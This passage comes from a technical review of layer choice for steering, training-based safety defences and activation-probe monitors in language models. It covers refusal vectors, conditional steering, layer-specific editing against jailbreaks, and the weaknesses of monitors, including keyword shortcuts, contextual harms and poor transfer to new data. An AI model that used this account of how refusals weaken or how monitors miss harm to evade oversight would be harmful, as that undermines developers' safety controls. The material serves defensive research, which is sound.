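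Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given location. In one case where editing had seemed to confirm where a behaviour was located, the best edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. This is another reason not to assume that the layer where a refusal vector works best is the one that normally determines whether a model refuses.

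Both studies looked for places to edit. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, instead added differences to activations, which is closer to steering. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (80 layers) write 28 dialogues in which people ranging from high-school students to professors planned a research project without stating their credentials. A probe for the other speaker's expertise was most accurate at layer 8 (79%, compared with 25% for guessing) and was close to chance by layer 40.

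The researchers then took pairs of dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference between the two dialogues' activations to the activations of one dialogue. A score of 1 meant that the change reached the last layer in full. The score was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 onward.

Some of this rise comes from the measure itself, because a change made right before the last layer is bound to reach it. The model's predictions are better evidence. Late changes replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none. The study covers only one model, which also wrote the dialogues, so the exact layers may not apply elsewhere.

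### What happens to an added vector

Suppose a developer adds a vector v at one layer, and let d be the difference this makes to the activation. At first d equals v. Every later layer k can then change it:

d(k+1) = d(k) + (output of layer k with steering − output of layer k without steering)

If adding the steering vector d doesn't change a layer's output, d passes through that layer unchanged. Otherwise, the layer can strengthen d, turn it into something else or cancel part of it. If each layer cancels 30% of what reaches it, 17% of d is left after five layers. If each layer instead adds 10%, d is 2.6 times as large after ten. Attention also spreads the change to later tokens.

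*Stories in Space* (2026) found an example of cancellation. The researchers steered a model at a layer where their probes worked well. The change was visible there but disappeared within a few layers, and the model's behaviour stayed the same. When they steered a range of layers instead, the effect lasted until the output.

The effect of a steering vector also depends on its length relative to the activation it is added to, because each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. Suppose activations have a length of 10 at layer 4 and 100 at layer 24. A vector of length 5 is then 50% as long as the activation at layer 4 but only 5% as long at layer 24. To make the same relative change at layer 24, the vector would need a length of 50.

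Activations grow with depth, by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base but 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, as *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured. If researchers test a vector of the same length at every layer, late layers may therefore look unresponsive only because the vector is small relative to the activations there. Difference-in-means vectors partly correct for this because harmful and harmless requests also move further apart with depth, as *Angular Steering* (2025) found.

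Even with the right size, a vector can come too late. After the last layer, the model scores each word w by multiplying the activation h by that word's vector u(w). Leaving the final rescaling aside, a vector added just before this step gives

score(w) = u(w)·(h + v) = u(w)·h + u(w)·v

The last term is the same for every prompt, so the vector raises the scores of words such as "sorry" by a fixed amount. No layer remains that could turn this increase into a decision about the request.

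Steering too early has other problems. In the first few layers, the model is still assembling words from tokens, so adding a strong vector may damage its understanding of the request, while later layers may cancel the effect of a weak one. The vector may also reflect only the presence of alarming words, because that may be the only difference between the two classes at those layers.

### Testing every layer

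*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* tested this trade-off by steering three multimodal models towards joy, anger and sadness. The vector was always 12% as long as the activation, so differences in relative size can't explain the results. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers, steering had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5 or 25 to 27. It worked best at layers 17 to 20, depending on the emotion. The table counts layers from 0. Its last column gives the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers.

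| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for steering | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The best layers for reading and steering were seven to ten layers apart. Still, the correlations are positive, so probe accuracy was not useless.

The paper's headline result is that steering was 26 times as effective away from the best layer for reading, but this compares steering at four layers with steering at one. When only one layer was steered at a time, the probability of joy according to a separate classifier rose by 0.15 at layer 18 and by 0.02 at layer 27. The result for MiniCPM also needs caution, because even steering at four layers had no reliable effect on that model.

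The paper proposes a formula for the best layer:

effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

Here θ is the probe accuracy a layer needs before steering works, and τ is the number of later layers needed to act on the vector. This example uses the values fitted to Qwen, θ = 0.54 and τ = 0, with invented probe accuracies of 0.60 at layer 10, 0.80 at layer 20 and 0.90 at layer 27. Because τ is 0, each layer's score is its accuracy above θ multiplied by the number of layers after it. The scores are 0.06 × 17 = 1.02, 0.26 × 7 = 1.82 and 0.36 × 0 = 0, so layer 20 scores highest of the three.

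With θ and τ fitted separately for each model, the formula gave the correct best layer for Qwen, but was off by one layer for Phi-4 and by nine for MiniCPM. Two adjustable parameters can easily fit one peak, so the large error for MiniCPM is more informative than the close fits for the other two models.

Other models don't follow a simple rule either. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the 32-layer Chameleon-7B distinguished spatial puzzles from logic puzzles perfectly at every layer, but intervening worked best at layer 5. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probing with steering in speech models. For speaker sex or gender in Whisper, probe accuracy and the benefit of steering were uncorrelated. Probe accuracy was highest at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation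 was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering.

For refusal, the middle third of the layers is a reasonable place to start. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found the best refusal vectors at layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen 3 8B. The best layers varied much more across Arditi and colleagues' 13 models, so developers still need to test each model. Small shifts can matter. EmoRSS, the correction for emotional wording, lost much of its benefit in Qwen when the researchers applied it one layer away.

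Such tests should measure damage as well as the intended effect. When Khindkar and Povarova steered the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B at layers 20, 25, 28 and 31, only layer 20 produced coherent text at every strength they tried. At layer 31, all the output was degenerate at one of the higher strengths.

Steering can also cause less obvious damage. Steering Qwen2.5-Omni towards joy at four layers raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 5.62 to 8.39. Its accuracy on school mathematics hardly changed, but it was only 16% before steering, so a loss would have been hard to detect.

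Steering several layers at once can work even where steering a single layer does not. The activation shifts in Llama-2-7B described earlier changed many refusals at every depth, but the researchers shifted seven layers at a time.

### Choosing layers automatically

Researchers can test every layer when they add one vector at a single layer. But a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers, so they have looked for ways to predict which sets will work.

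Many of these methods build on contrastive activation addition (Rimsky et al., 2024). According to *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026), researchers compute the steering vector by taking the model's mean activation on questions with desired answers and subtracting its mean activation on the same questions with undesired answers. They then add the vector at the same single layer for every input.

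*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo et al., 2026) compared several ways of choosing the layer without test runs. One picks the layer where the two classes are easiest to separate. Another, LayerNavigator, also considers whether the differences between paired activations point the same way. The experiments steered five models towards six personality traits and measured the probability each model gave to the answer ("Yes" or "No") that fitted the trait. The table shows the average probability when one layer was steered.

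| Model | No steering | Most separable layer | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 72.8% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3% | 61.1% | 63.9% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 82.8% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 83.2% |

Steering randomly chosen layers worked better than steering the most separable ones in 10 of 15 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. The comparisons covered steering one, two or three layers at once. These results are the most direct evidence here against choosing a layer by how well it separates the classes.

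TopoSteer treats the difference within each pair as a point and measures the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. It picks the layer with the longest network, where the differences vary most from pair to pair. Nguyen and colleagues prove that more of this variation raises their score and lowers separability. They don't prove that it improves steering, and a single average vector might represent varied pairs less well.

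The standard version beat LayerNavigator in seven of the 15 comparisons, lost in seven and tied in one. A version that ignores the lengths of the differences won ten and lost four. This counts against the method's rationale, which is that LayerNavigator goes wrong by ignoring those lengths.

The largest gains were in the 36-layer Qwen 3B. For conscientiousness, the second version selected the last three layers and reached 84.9%, while LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%. These results are based on one-word answers, so they don't show whether steering so late would also change a longer reply.

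All these methods use the same layers for every input, but the best layer may depend on the question. Gadgil and colleagues tested this on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality and AI risk. They added each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to

log P(desired answer) − log P(undesired answer)

The slope of this line, called steerability, measures how much the preference changes as the vector gets stronger. A negative slope means steering moves the preference opposite to the intended direction.

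Choosing the best layer for each question in hindsight increased steerability over the best fixed layer by 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers). The best layers ranged from early to late. These gains are an upper limit, because choosing a layer in advance can't do better than choosing it in hindsight.

The group's method, W2S, trains a small network to predict the best layer from the text of the prompt. It increased average steerability by 19% in Llama (from 1.26 to 1.50) and by 12% in Qwen (from 1.49 to 1.68). In Llama, the share of questions where steering worked in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85%.

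In a test with longer replies, the researchers steered the models towards safer answers. Llama's average steerability was −0.05 with a fixed layer and 0.86 with W2S. Even with W2S, steering worked as intended on only 56% of the examples. GPT-5.5 rated the steered text above 4.5 out of 5 for fluency, coherence and lack of repetition, about the same as unsteered text.

W2S-Multi, from *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), learns from trial runs at different layers to choose several layers for each input. When Nguyen and colleagues compared it with TopoSteer, it averaged 81.3% against 78.9% but took almost twice as long. Trial runs apparently still predict success better than the shape of the activations does.

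### Reading one layer and changing others

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests usually makes it refuse harmless ones as well. As a warning about this kind of steering, *PatchBench* (2026) includes a test that added a refusal vector to the middle half of the layers for every prompt, which also noticeably worsened the answers to harmless requests.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, avoid this by checking the request first. Their method, CAST, uses two vectors. The condition vector c represents harmful requests, and the refusal vector v pushes the model to decline. At the layers to be changed,

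new h = h + αv if the request passes the check, and h otherwise

The check measures how closely the activation at an earlier layer aligns with c and compares the result with a threshold. It runs once, while the model processes the prompt. If the request passes, the model adds v for every token of the reply.

The researchers found c by averaging activations over all tokens of harmful and harmless prompts and taking the direction along which the averages varied most. They found v the same way, using openings that refused or complied, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". Both kinds of opening followed the same harmless instructions, so v should contain little information about harm.

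The table gives the layers they chose. The arrows go from the unsteered model's refusal rate to the rate with CAST, and the last column shows the result of adding v to every prompt.

| Model (layers) | Layer read | Layers changed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmless refused, always steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B (24) | 8 | 10–20 | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% | 96.4% |
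| Danube 3 4B (24) | 15 | 17–22 | 46.2% → 69.8% | 0.6% → 1.8% | 46.0% |
| OLMo 7B (32) | 8 | 12–28, some skipped | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% | 89.6% |
| Zephyr 7B (32) | 2 | 10–28, every second | 35.8% → 88.2% | 0.2% → 6.8% | 94.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B (32) | 7 | 15, 17–24 | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% | 91.8% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B (32) | 8 | 15–31 | 25.8% → 83.3% | 2.4% → 3.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B (63) | 7 | 36–61 | 80.7% → 86.7% | 3.0% → 3.2% | 80.6% |

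CAST made every model refuse more harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones rose by at most 6.6 percentage points. CAST detects harmful requests separately from steering the response, which fits what Li and Harris found. Harmful intent was already detectable in earlier layers, but running or skipping a single later layer could still change whether the answer was safe.

The rates also show how much depends on the check. If the requests it flags are otherwise typical, the share flagged is roughly

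(refusals with CAST − refusals unsteered) / (refusals always steered − refusals unsteered)

Hermes refused 19.3% of harmful requests without steering, 83.3% when steered only on requests the check flagged, and 98.0% when always steered, so the check flagged about (83.3 − 19.3) / (98.0 − 19.3) = 81% of them. It flagged about 1.5% of harmless requests. A stronger refusal vector would hardly help with the other 19% of harmful requests, because the vector isn't added when the check misses a request.

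Lee and colleagues read harm at layers 2 to 8 in six of the seven models, but they report searching only the first half of each model. The layer they used for Danube, 15 of 24, is outside that range. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reused CAST with a similar limit and cited Lee and colleagues as evidence that early layers are the most reliable. Neither study tested whether a later layer would do better.

The test was also easy to pass with an early layer. In both training and testing, the harmful prompts came from or imitated one collection, Sorry-Bench, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. As the previous section showed, a probe can separate such collections by words or phrasing. The researchers did not test harmless requests with alarming words, such as the question about killing a Python process, which a false alarm would cause the model to refuse. They also counted any reply containing a word such as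 "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, so some harmful answers that included a warning may have counted as safe.

Early checks may be better suited to rules about topics, because vocabulary reveals a topic much more reliably than it reveals a harmful purpose. Lee and colleagues also built condition vectors for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime and health. They had GPT-4o rewrite the same prompts for each topic, keeping the first word the same and the length similar, which left fewer differences in form. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the best layers for the check were 3 to 7.

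Developers can combine these checks, for instance to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal advice. They can also reverse one, so that a health assistant declines everything except health questions. Reversing a check worked better for topics that differed more from the others.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no check with a learned matrix Δ, which turns each activation into its own steering vector:

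new h = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the steering strength. Training makes Δh almost zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector for malicious ones. The method reads and changes the same activation, so it needs a layer that is good for both reading and steering. CAST can read at one layer and steer at another, so researchers could keep the steered layers fixed, move the check from layer to layer, and count refusals on matched prompts.

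## Should training-based defences target the early layers?

Steering changes a model's activations every time it runs, while training-based defences change its weights once. Developers choose which layers to train, or which to protect when someone later fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data). The few direct comparisons suggest that training the last third of the layers works worst, but they give little reason to prefer the early layers to the middle ones.

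### Editing early layers to change late ones

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, made the best-known case for early layers. The group includes the three researchers who ran the layer-removal experiments described earlier. Their method, LED, has three steps:

1. Find the "safety layers". As in the removal tests, the researchers skip runs of consecutive layers, and every layer in a run gets a point if the model then answers a harmful prompt. The layers with the most points are the safety layers.
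2. Find the "toxic layers". The researchers run successful jailbreaks and use the logit lens to divide the score of the harmful reply's token by the highest score of any token. If a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the model goes on to say "Sure", the ratio is 0.67. Layers that average above 0.5 become the targets.
3. Train the safety layers, plus a few others, until the target layers decode to a refusal. For each target layer t, the loss is −log P(refusal | harmful prompt, activation at layer t).

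In Mistral-7B, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0, the group trained layers 2 to 6 and 13 to 15, with layers 29 to 31 as targets. The average success rate of five jailbreak attacks fell from 97.0% to 11.3%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10, fell from 7.26 to 7.08. In Llama-2-7B, training layers 4 to 6 and 13 to 15 lowered the attack success rate from 20.8% to 0.4% and the MT-Bench score from 6.55 to 6.48.

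The search for safety layers may favour early ones. It starts at layer 1 and, according to the paper's description, stops at the first harmful answer. If removing layers 3 to 5 and removing layers 12 to 14 would each produce a harmful answer, only layers 3 to 5 get points. The paper's pseudocode doesn't include this stopping step, so the size of the bias depends on which version the researchers ran.

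They also trained different sets of layers in Mistral-7B. The last column averages four of the attacks.

| Layers trained (of 32) | MT-Bench | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.26 | 96% |
| 4 | 6.94 | 21% |
| 13 | 7.13 | 25% |
| 26 | 7.04 | 87% |
| 2–9 | 6.64 | 9% |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 7.08 | 11% |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 6.78 | 24% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that early layers are crucial, although training layer 13, which is in the middle third and was not one of the safety layers, worked almost as well as training layer 4 and reduced helpfulness less. Training only eight early layers (2 to 9) gave the lowest attack success but the largest loss of helpfulness, which they attribute to the model becoming too sensitive to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They did not test eight middle layers or eight random ones for comparison.

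Changing an early layer, like shifting its activations, also has an advantage unrelated to detecting harm, because the change can affect every later layer.

The training objective may matter more than which layers are trained. The group also used LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices added to the original weights, to train the final output in the usual way. Training all layers this way on the same data lowered average attack success only to 47.6%, and training the safety layers alone barely helped against most attacks. The researchers suggest that LED works because it trains several late layers to produce refusals, not just the last one.

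### Training selected neurons

Zhao and colleagues, who switched off "safety neurons" in 2025, also trained them. They define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix, and a safety neuron as one whose removal noticeably changes the activations on every harmful prompt in a collection. Their method, SN-Tune, trains only these neurons, about 0.5% of the weights, on 50 examples of refusals. It is not strictly an early-layer defence because it trains safety neurons in any layer, although the group found in its earlier experiment that refusals depend on the neurons in the first 10 to 16 of 32 layers.

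The rate of harmful answers, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of attack, fell from 65.5% to 2.0% in Llama-3-8B and from 70.8% to 4.5% in Mistral-7B. Mistral's average score on three tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly, from 58.3 to 59.0. After longer training, with ten passes through the data, a Llama-2 base model gave no harmful answers, but its ability score also fell to zero.

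The researchers used random neurons as a control when switching neurons off, but not in their main training experiments. They compare SN-Tune with circuit breakers, which train the model to interrupt its own harmful outputs. The two methods therefore differ in much more than which weights they train. Training a random 0.5% of the weights on 50 refusals might work nearly as well as SN-Tune.

The selection method also affects where safety seems to be located. In Llama-2-7B, 77% of the safety neurons were in the attention parts, whereas Zong and colleagues transferred far more refusals between two other models by copying feed-forward weights. *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks* (2026) selects different neurons for each type of attack and reports safe replies more than 90% of the time. If the best neurons to train depend on the attack, no single set of layers is likely to be best for all attacks.

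### Keeping a model safe during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless. After Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics, its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 41%. Applying SN-Tune before the mathematics training lowered that rate only to 38%. A version that leaves out neurons also needed for ordinary text lowered it to 26% and barely changed the model's mathematics score (26.2, against 26.5 without protection).

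*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that freezing a model's middle "safety layers" during fine-tuning preserves much more of its safety than full fine-tuning does, while maintaining performance on the new task and using less computing power. But freezing any block of layers might preserve some safety simply because fewer weights change. The informative comparison is with freezing an equally large block elsewhere in the model.

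Freezing also has a limit, because the layers before the frozen block can still change its input and the layers after it can stop using its output. *NLSR* (2024) cites a similar earlier finding that freezing safety-critical neurons does not fully protect a model against malicious fine-tuning.

Another option is to filter the training data instead of changing the weights. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li et al., 2025) presents LARF, a method for finding harmless training examples that still weaken refusals. LARF first scales each layer's weights up or down by 10% or 20% and counts how often the model refuses 110 harmless requests with alarming verbs, such as "kill time". It then picks the most sensitive layer, which was 13 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, 16 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

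None of these layers is early, but the researchers tested only layer 11 and above, because they accepted previous work's claim that earlier layers "lack safety awareness".

At the chosen layer, LARF compares each training example with two averages, one over harmful requests that a model answered and one over the same requests with refusals:

score = similarity to the answered requests − similarity to the refused ones

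High-scoring examples are the ones to remove. To check the scores, the group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 Alpaca examples. With the highest-scoring examples, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 3.5% to 39.0%. With random examples, the rate rose to 18.5%, and with the lowest-scoring ones, it fell to zero.

Filtering had a smaller effect in practice. The group removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples before fine-tuning three models on coding, medicine or mathematics. This lowered the rate of the most harmful answers by 0 to 6 percentage points compared with removing 2,000 at random. Scores on the new tasks changed by less than one point.

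Li and colleagues compared layers 11 to 31 of Llama-3-8B by using each one to select 1,000 examples that would be harmful to train on. The examples selected using layer 13 were the most damaging. This is good evidence for using layer 13 rather than a later layer, but the comparison didn't include layers 0 to 10.

It is also unclear what the layer detects. In Llama-3-8B, the highest-scoring Alpaca answers averaged about 350 tokens, against 138 for the whole dataset, and were much more likely to be lists. Harmful instructions are usually longer than refusals, so the score may partly reflect length and layout. The researchers think that long, list-like answers weaken a model's habit of refusing briefly. If so, removing the longest answers might also work.

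### Training a block of middle layers

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful comparison of early, middle and late layers. It introduces GOAL, which trains a model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous while still refusing harmful ones. GOAL adds LoRA matrices to one block of layers and trains them on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 that models tend to refuse by mistake.

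GOAL changes this training in two ways. First, it adjusts the gradient, which determines how each example changes the weights. Harmful examples push the weights in a few similar directions, and GOAL removes those directions from the gradients of the 100 easily refused requests:

new gradient = g − VVᵀg

Here g is the original gradient and the columns of V are the ten main directions. If g were (3, 4) and the only direction to remove were (1, 0), the new gradient would be (0, 4). Second, an extra loss pushes harmful and easily refused requests apart in the last layer's activations.

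The researchers chose the block of layers over which the model's representations of harmful and ordinary requests move apart fastest, measured by cosine similarity. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these were layers 12 to 22 of 32, counting from 1. They also trained other blocks with the same settings. The second column below gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered, as judged by GPT-5.1 and averaged over five benchmarks. The third gives the share of replies to 516 harmful requests that were safe.

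| Layers trained (of 32) | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 99.8% |
| 1–11 | 81.3% | 99.2% |
| 12–22 | 90.9% | 98.6% |
| 14–24 | 80.9% | Not reported |
| 23–32 | 76.6% | 98.3% |
| 13 only | 73.6% | Not reported |
| 1–32 | 90.9% | 99.4% |

Training layers 12 to 22 worked better than training layers 14 to 24 on all five benchmarks, by 2.7 to 14.6 percentage points. It also matched training all 32 layers while updating about a third as many weights. The loss in ability was negligible, with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 46.8% before and after training.

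This is the clearest evidence here for targeting the middle layers, but the gap is surprisingly large. Layers 14 to 24 share nine of their eleven layers with the chosen block, layers 12 to 22, yet they did no better than layers 1 to 11. Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the gap, since scores for the chosen block varied by less than one percentage point across five runs. The fixed settings could explain it if the learning rate suits layers 12 to 22 better than the other blocks.

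Chen and colleagues also trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look dangerous. On these harder examples, the probes did little better than chance at layer 1, with an AUROC of 0.61. The AUROC rose to 0.76 at layer 9, peaked at 0.86 at layer 13 and fell to 0.68 at layer 29. But when only layer 13 was trained, the model did worse on harmless requests than when any of the blocks was trained. Layer 13 has far fewer weights than a block, so this result doesn't rule it out as the best single layer to train.

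The study includes a random control for gradient directions but not for layers. The average share of harmless requests answered was 85.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 81.1% when ten random directions were removed, and 87.4% when the ten harmful directions were removed. This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters, but the choice of layers needs the same kind of test.

### What a random-layer control would involve

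Defences have succeeded at very different depths. LED trains layers as early as layer 2 of 32, GOAL trains layers 12 to 22, and HARC, which links harmfulness to refusal, works on layers 25 to 28. A defence that succeeds at its chosen layers is therefore weak evidence that safety resides there, because it might have worked about as well at other layers.

For LED, researchers could draw 19 random sets of eight layers and train each with the same data, targets and loss. If the method of choosing layers made no difference, LED's own set would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing best. Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for every set, and measure ability and over-refusal as well as attack success, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise score best.

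Testing GOAL doesn't require choosing blocks of layers at random, because a 32-layer model has only 22 blocks of eleven consecutive layers. One training run takes about 12 minutes on a single GPU, so training all 22 would take less than five hours, plus the time to test them. The comparison with all 32 layers should also use the same number of trained weights. GOAL's LoRA matrices have rank 16, which sets their size, so spreading the same number of weights over every layer would mean a rank of about 16 × 11 / 32 = 5.5.

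The block that did best in such a comparison would be the best place to train, but not necessarily where the original model detects harm. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that editing the layers that seemed to store a fact worked no better than editing other layers.

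## Which layers should a monitor read?

A monitor doesn't change the model, so developers only need a layer where a probe can tell harmful inputs or outputs from harmless ones. Checking an early layer seems to take little compute and allow a warning before the model has written anything. But a probe there may flag harmless text because of keywords and miss harm that is clear only from context.

### What stopping early saves

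A probe on the model that answers the user adds almost no computation at any depth, because that model computes its activations anyway. Reading layer 4 instead of layer 20 saves computation only if the model stops at layer 4. It also gives little extra warning, because even a probe on the last layer can block a request before any output appears.

Stopping the model at an early layer saves computation only on the prompts that are blocked. Suppose a probe reads layer 8 of a 32-layer model and flags 1% of prompts, which are then blocked. Skipping the other 24 layers for those prompts saves 0.75% of the total prompt-processing computation. Not generating replies to them saves more, but a probe at layer 30 would also provide that saving.

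Stopping early is worth more when a separate model does the monitoring, since nobody needs that model's output. If the probe reads layer l of L, the developers can delete all the layers after it:

share of computation saved = (L − l) / L

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, built a monitor of this kind for agents, called TACIT. It runs the record of an agent's instructions, tool calls and results through Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, and a linear probe labels the record safe or unsafe. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the probe flags):

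F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes. On validation data, it rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and ended at 79.0 at the last layer. Stopping at layer 22 would skip 14 of 36 layers, or about 39% of the computation, though the researchers calculated this saving and did not measure it. The gain over the last layer is small, so saving computation is the better reason to stop at layer 22.

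### Harm that depends on context

Layer 22 is in the middle third of the network. There is good reason not to stop much earlier when monitoring agents, because an agent can do harm even when no message looks harmful. In one of Jiao and Anderson's examples, a user asks an agent to review an invoice, and the agent pays it. The payment names the right vendor and amount, but the user never authorised it.

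To study such cases, the researchers used pairs of records that differed only in that one lacked some of the information describing the tool the agent called. The messages and final action were the same in both. The researchers tested three guard models, which are separate models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guards' own verdicts ranked the unsafe record above the safe one no more often than chance.

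A difference-in-means direction inside the same guards ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. It did best in intermediate layers and worse towards the last. As a control, the researchers removed the same information from the description of a tool that the agent never called, and the ranking fell to near chance. The ranking therefore depended on the model connecting the action with the tool it used, not just on detecting missing words.

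The direction for this kind of harm was nearly perpendicular to the direction for openly harmful content, and each direction did worse on the other's pairs. A monitor trained only on harmful requests could therefore miss unsafe actions, whichever layer it reads.

The source of the data mattered far more than the choice between layer 22 and the last layer. TACIT's probe had an average macro-F1 of 80.7 on test records from the six benchmarks it was trained on. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn, the average fell to 62.6, barely above the best existing guard's 61.1.

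### Early in the network or early in the text

"Early detection" can also mean detection early in the text, which has little to do with layer depth. Suppose a reply about chemistry starts harmlessly and turns dangerous in its third paragraph. A probe at layer 28 that fires on the last token of the prompt does so before the reply begins, whereas a probe at layer 5 that fires on the dangerous sentence is too late to prevent it.

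In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), De Negri, Sartori and colleagues tested whether probes can warn of a failure before it starts. They studied repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop until it reaches its length limit. They marked the token where each loop began and trained probes to fire starting 256 tokens before that point. They set each probe's threshold so that it raised an alarm on at most 5% of normal validation responses.

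In the 32-layer Apertus-8B, the probe's AUROC for telling looping responses from normal ones was above 0.96 at every layer. But the probe flagged seven times as large a share of the last 256 tokens before the loop at the best layer as at the worst. The AUROC did not reflect this difference because it used only each response's highest token score, which usually came from deep inside the loop. Even a rule that fired only when a response hit the length limit had an AUROC of 0.999, although by then the loop had filled the response.

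The table shows the layer that gave the best warnings in each model, with layers counted from 0.

| Model (32 layers) | Layer | First alarm came before the loop | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 15 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The probe at the earliest layer raised its alarms latest. The model probably explains this more than the layer does, because even a probe at layer 11 of Mistral, with extra trained weights in the layers below it, usually fired after the loop had begun. The signal may not exist in Mistral before the first repetition. The warnings also depended on the source of the prompts. On prompts from two sources left out of training, the Llama probe fired before the loop only 20% of the time.

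De Negri and colleagues did not test harmful content, which may behave differently. A probe on the prompt can often warn of a harmful request, but not of the unprompted deception that Luikham studied, so a monitor for such deception has to keep reading while the model writes.

### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose a model receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a probe flags 90% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 900 harmful prompts and 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

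A second check can then run on only the 10,890 flagged prompts. If it catches 95% of harmful prompts and has a 5% false-alarm rate, and if its errors are independent of the first check's, it flags 855 harmful prompts and about 500 harmless ones.

Independence does most of the work here. Suppose both checks react to the same words, so that the second also flags half of the harmless prompts that fooled the first:

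| Checks | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Both, with independent mistakes | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Both, with shared keywords | 855 | 4,995 | 15% |

Two probes on neighbouring layers are unlikely to be independent, because they read nearly the same residual stream. Probes on an early and a middle layer should differ more, but both may still have learned the same shortcut from the same training data.

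### What several layers add

A monitor can also combine scores from several layers into one, instead of running two checks in sequence. In *Geometry-Lite* (2026), Sim and Park measured how much this helps detect harmful prompts, using seven benchmarks and nine chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All the probes read the last token of the prompt. Sim and Park chose the best single layer using validation data from the training set.

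The simplest combination used a linear probe at every layer and a second classifier trained on the probes' scores. Another replaced the linear probes with difference-in-means directions. Geometry-Lite scores each layer in three ways and summarises the results in 39 numbers, such as the share of layers at which the prompt falls on the harmful side. The last column of the table gives the average AUROC on benchmarks left out of training.

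| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 3% false alarms | AUROC on new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 56.4% | 0.842 |
| Difference-in-means, all layers | 0.911 | 46.6% | 0.889 |
| Linear probes, all layers | 0.954 | 64.1% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 64.3% | 0.898 |

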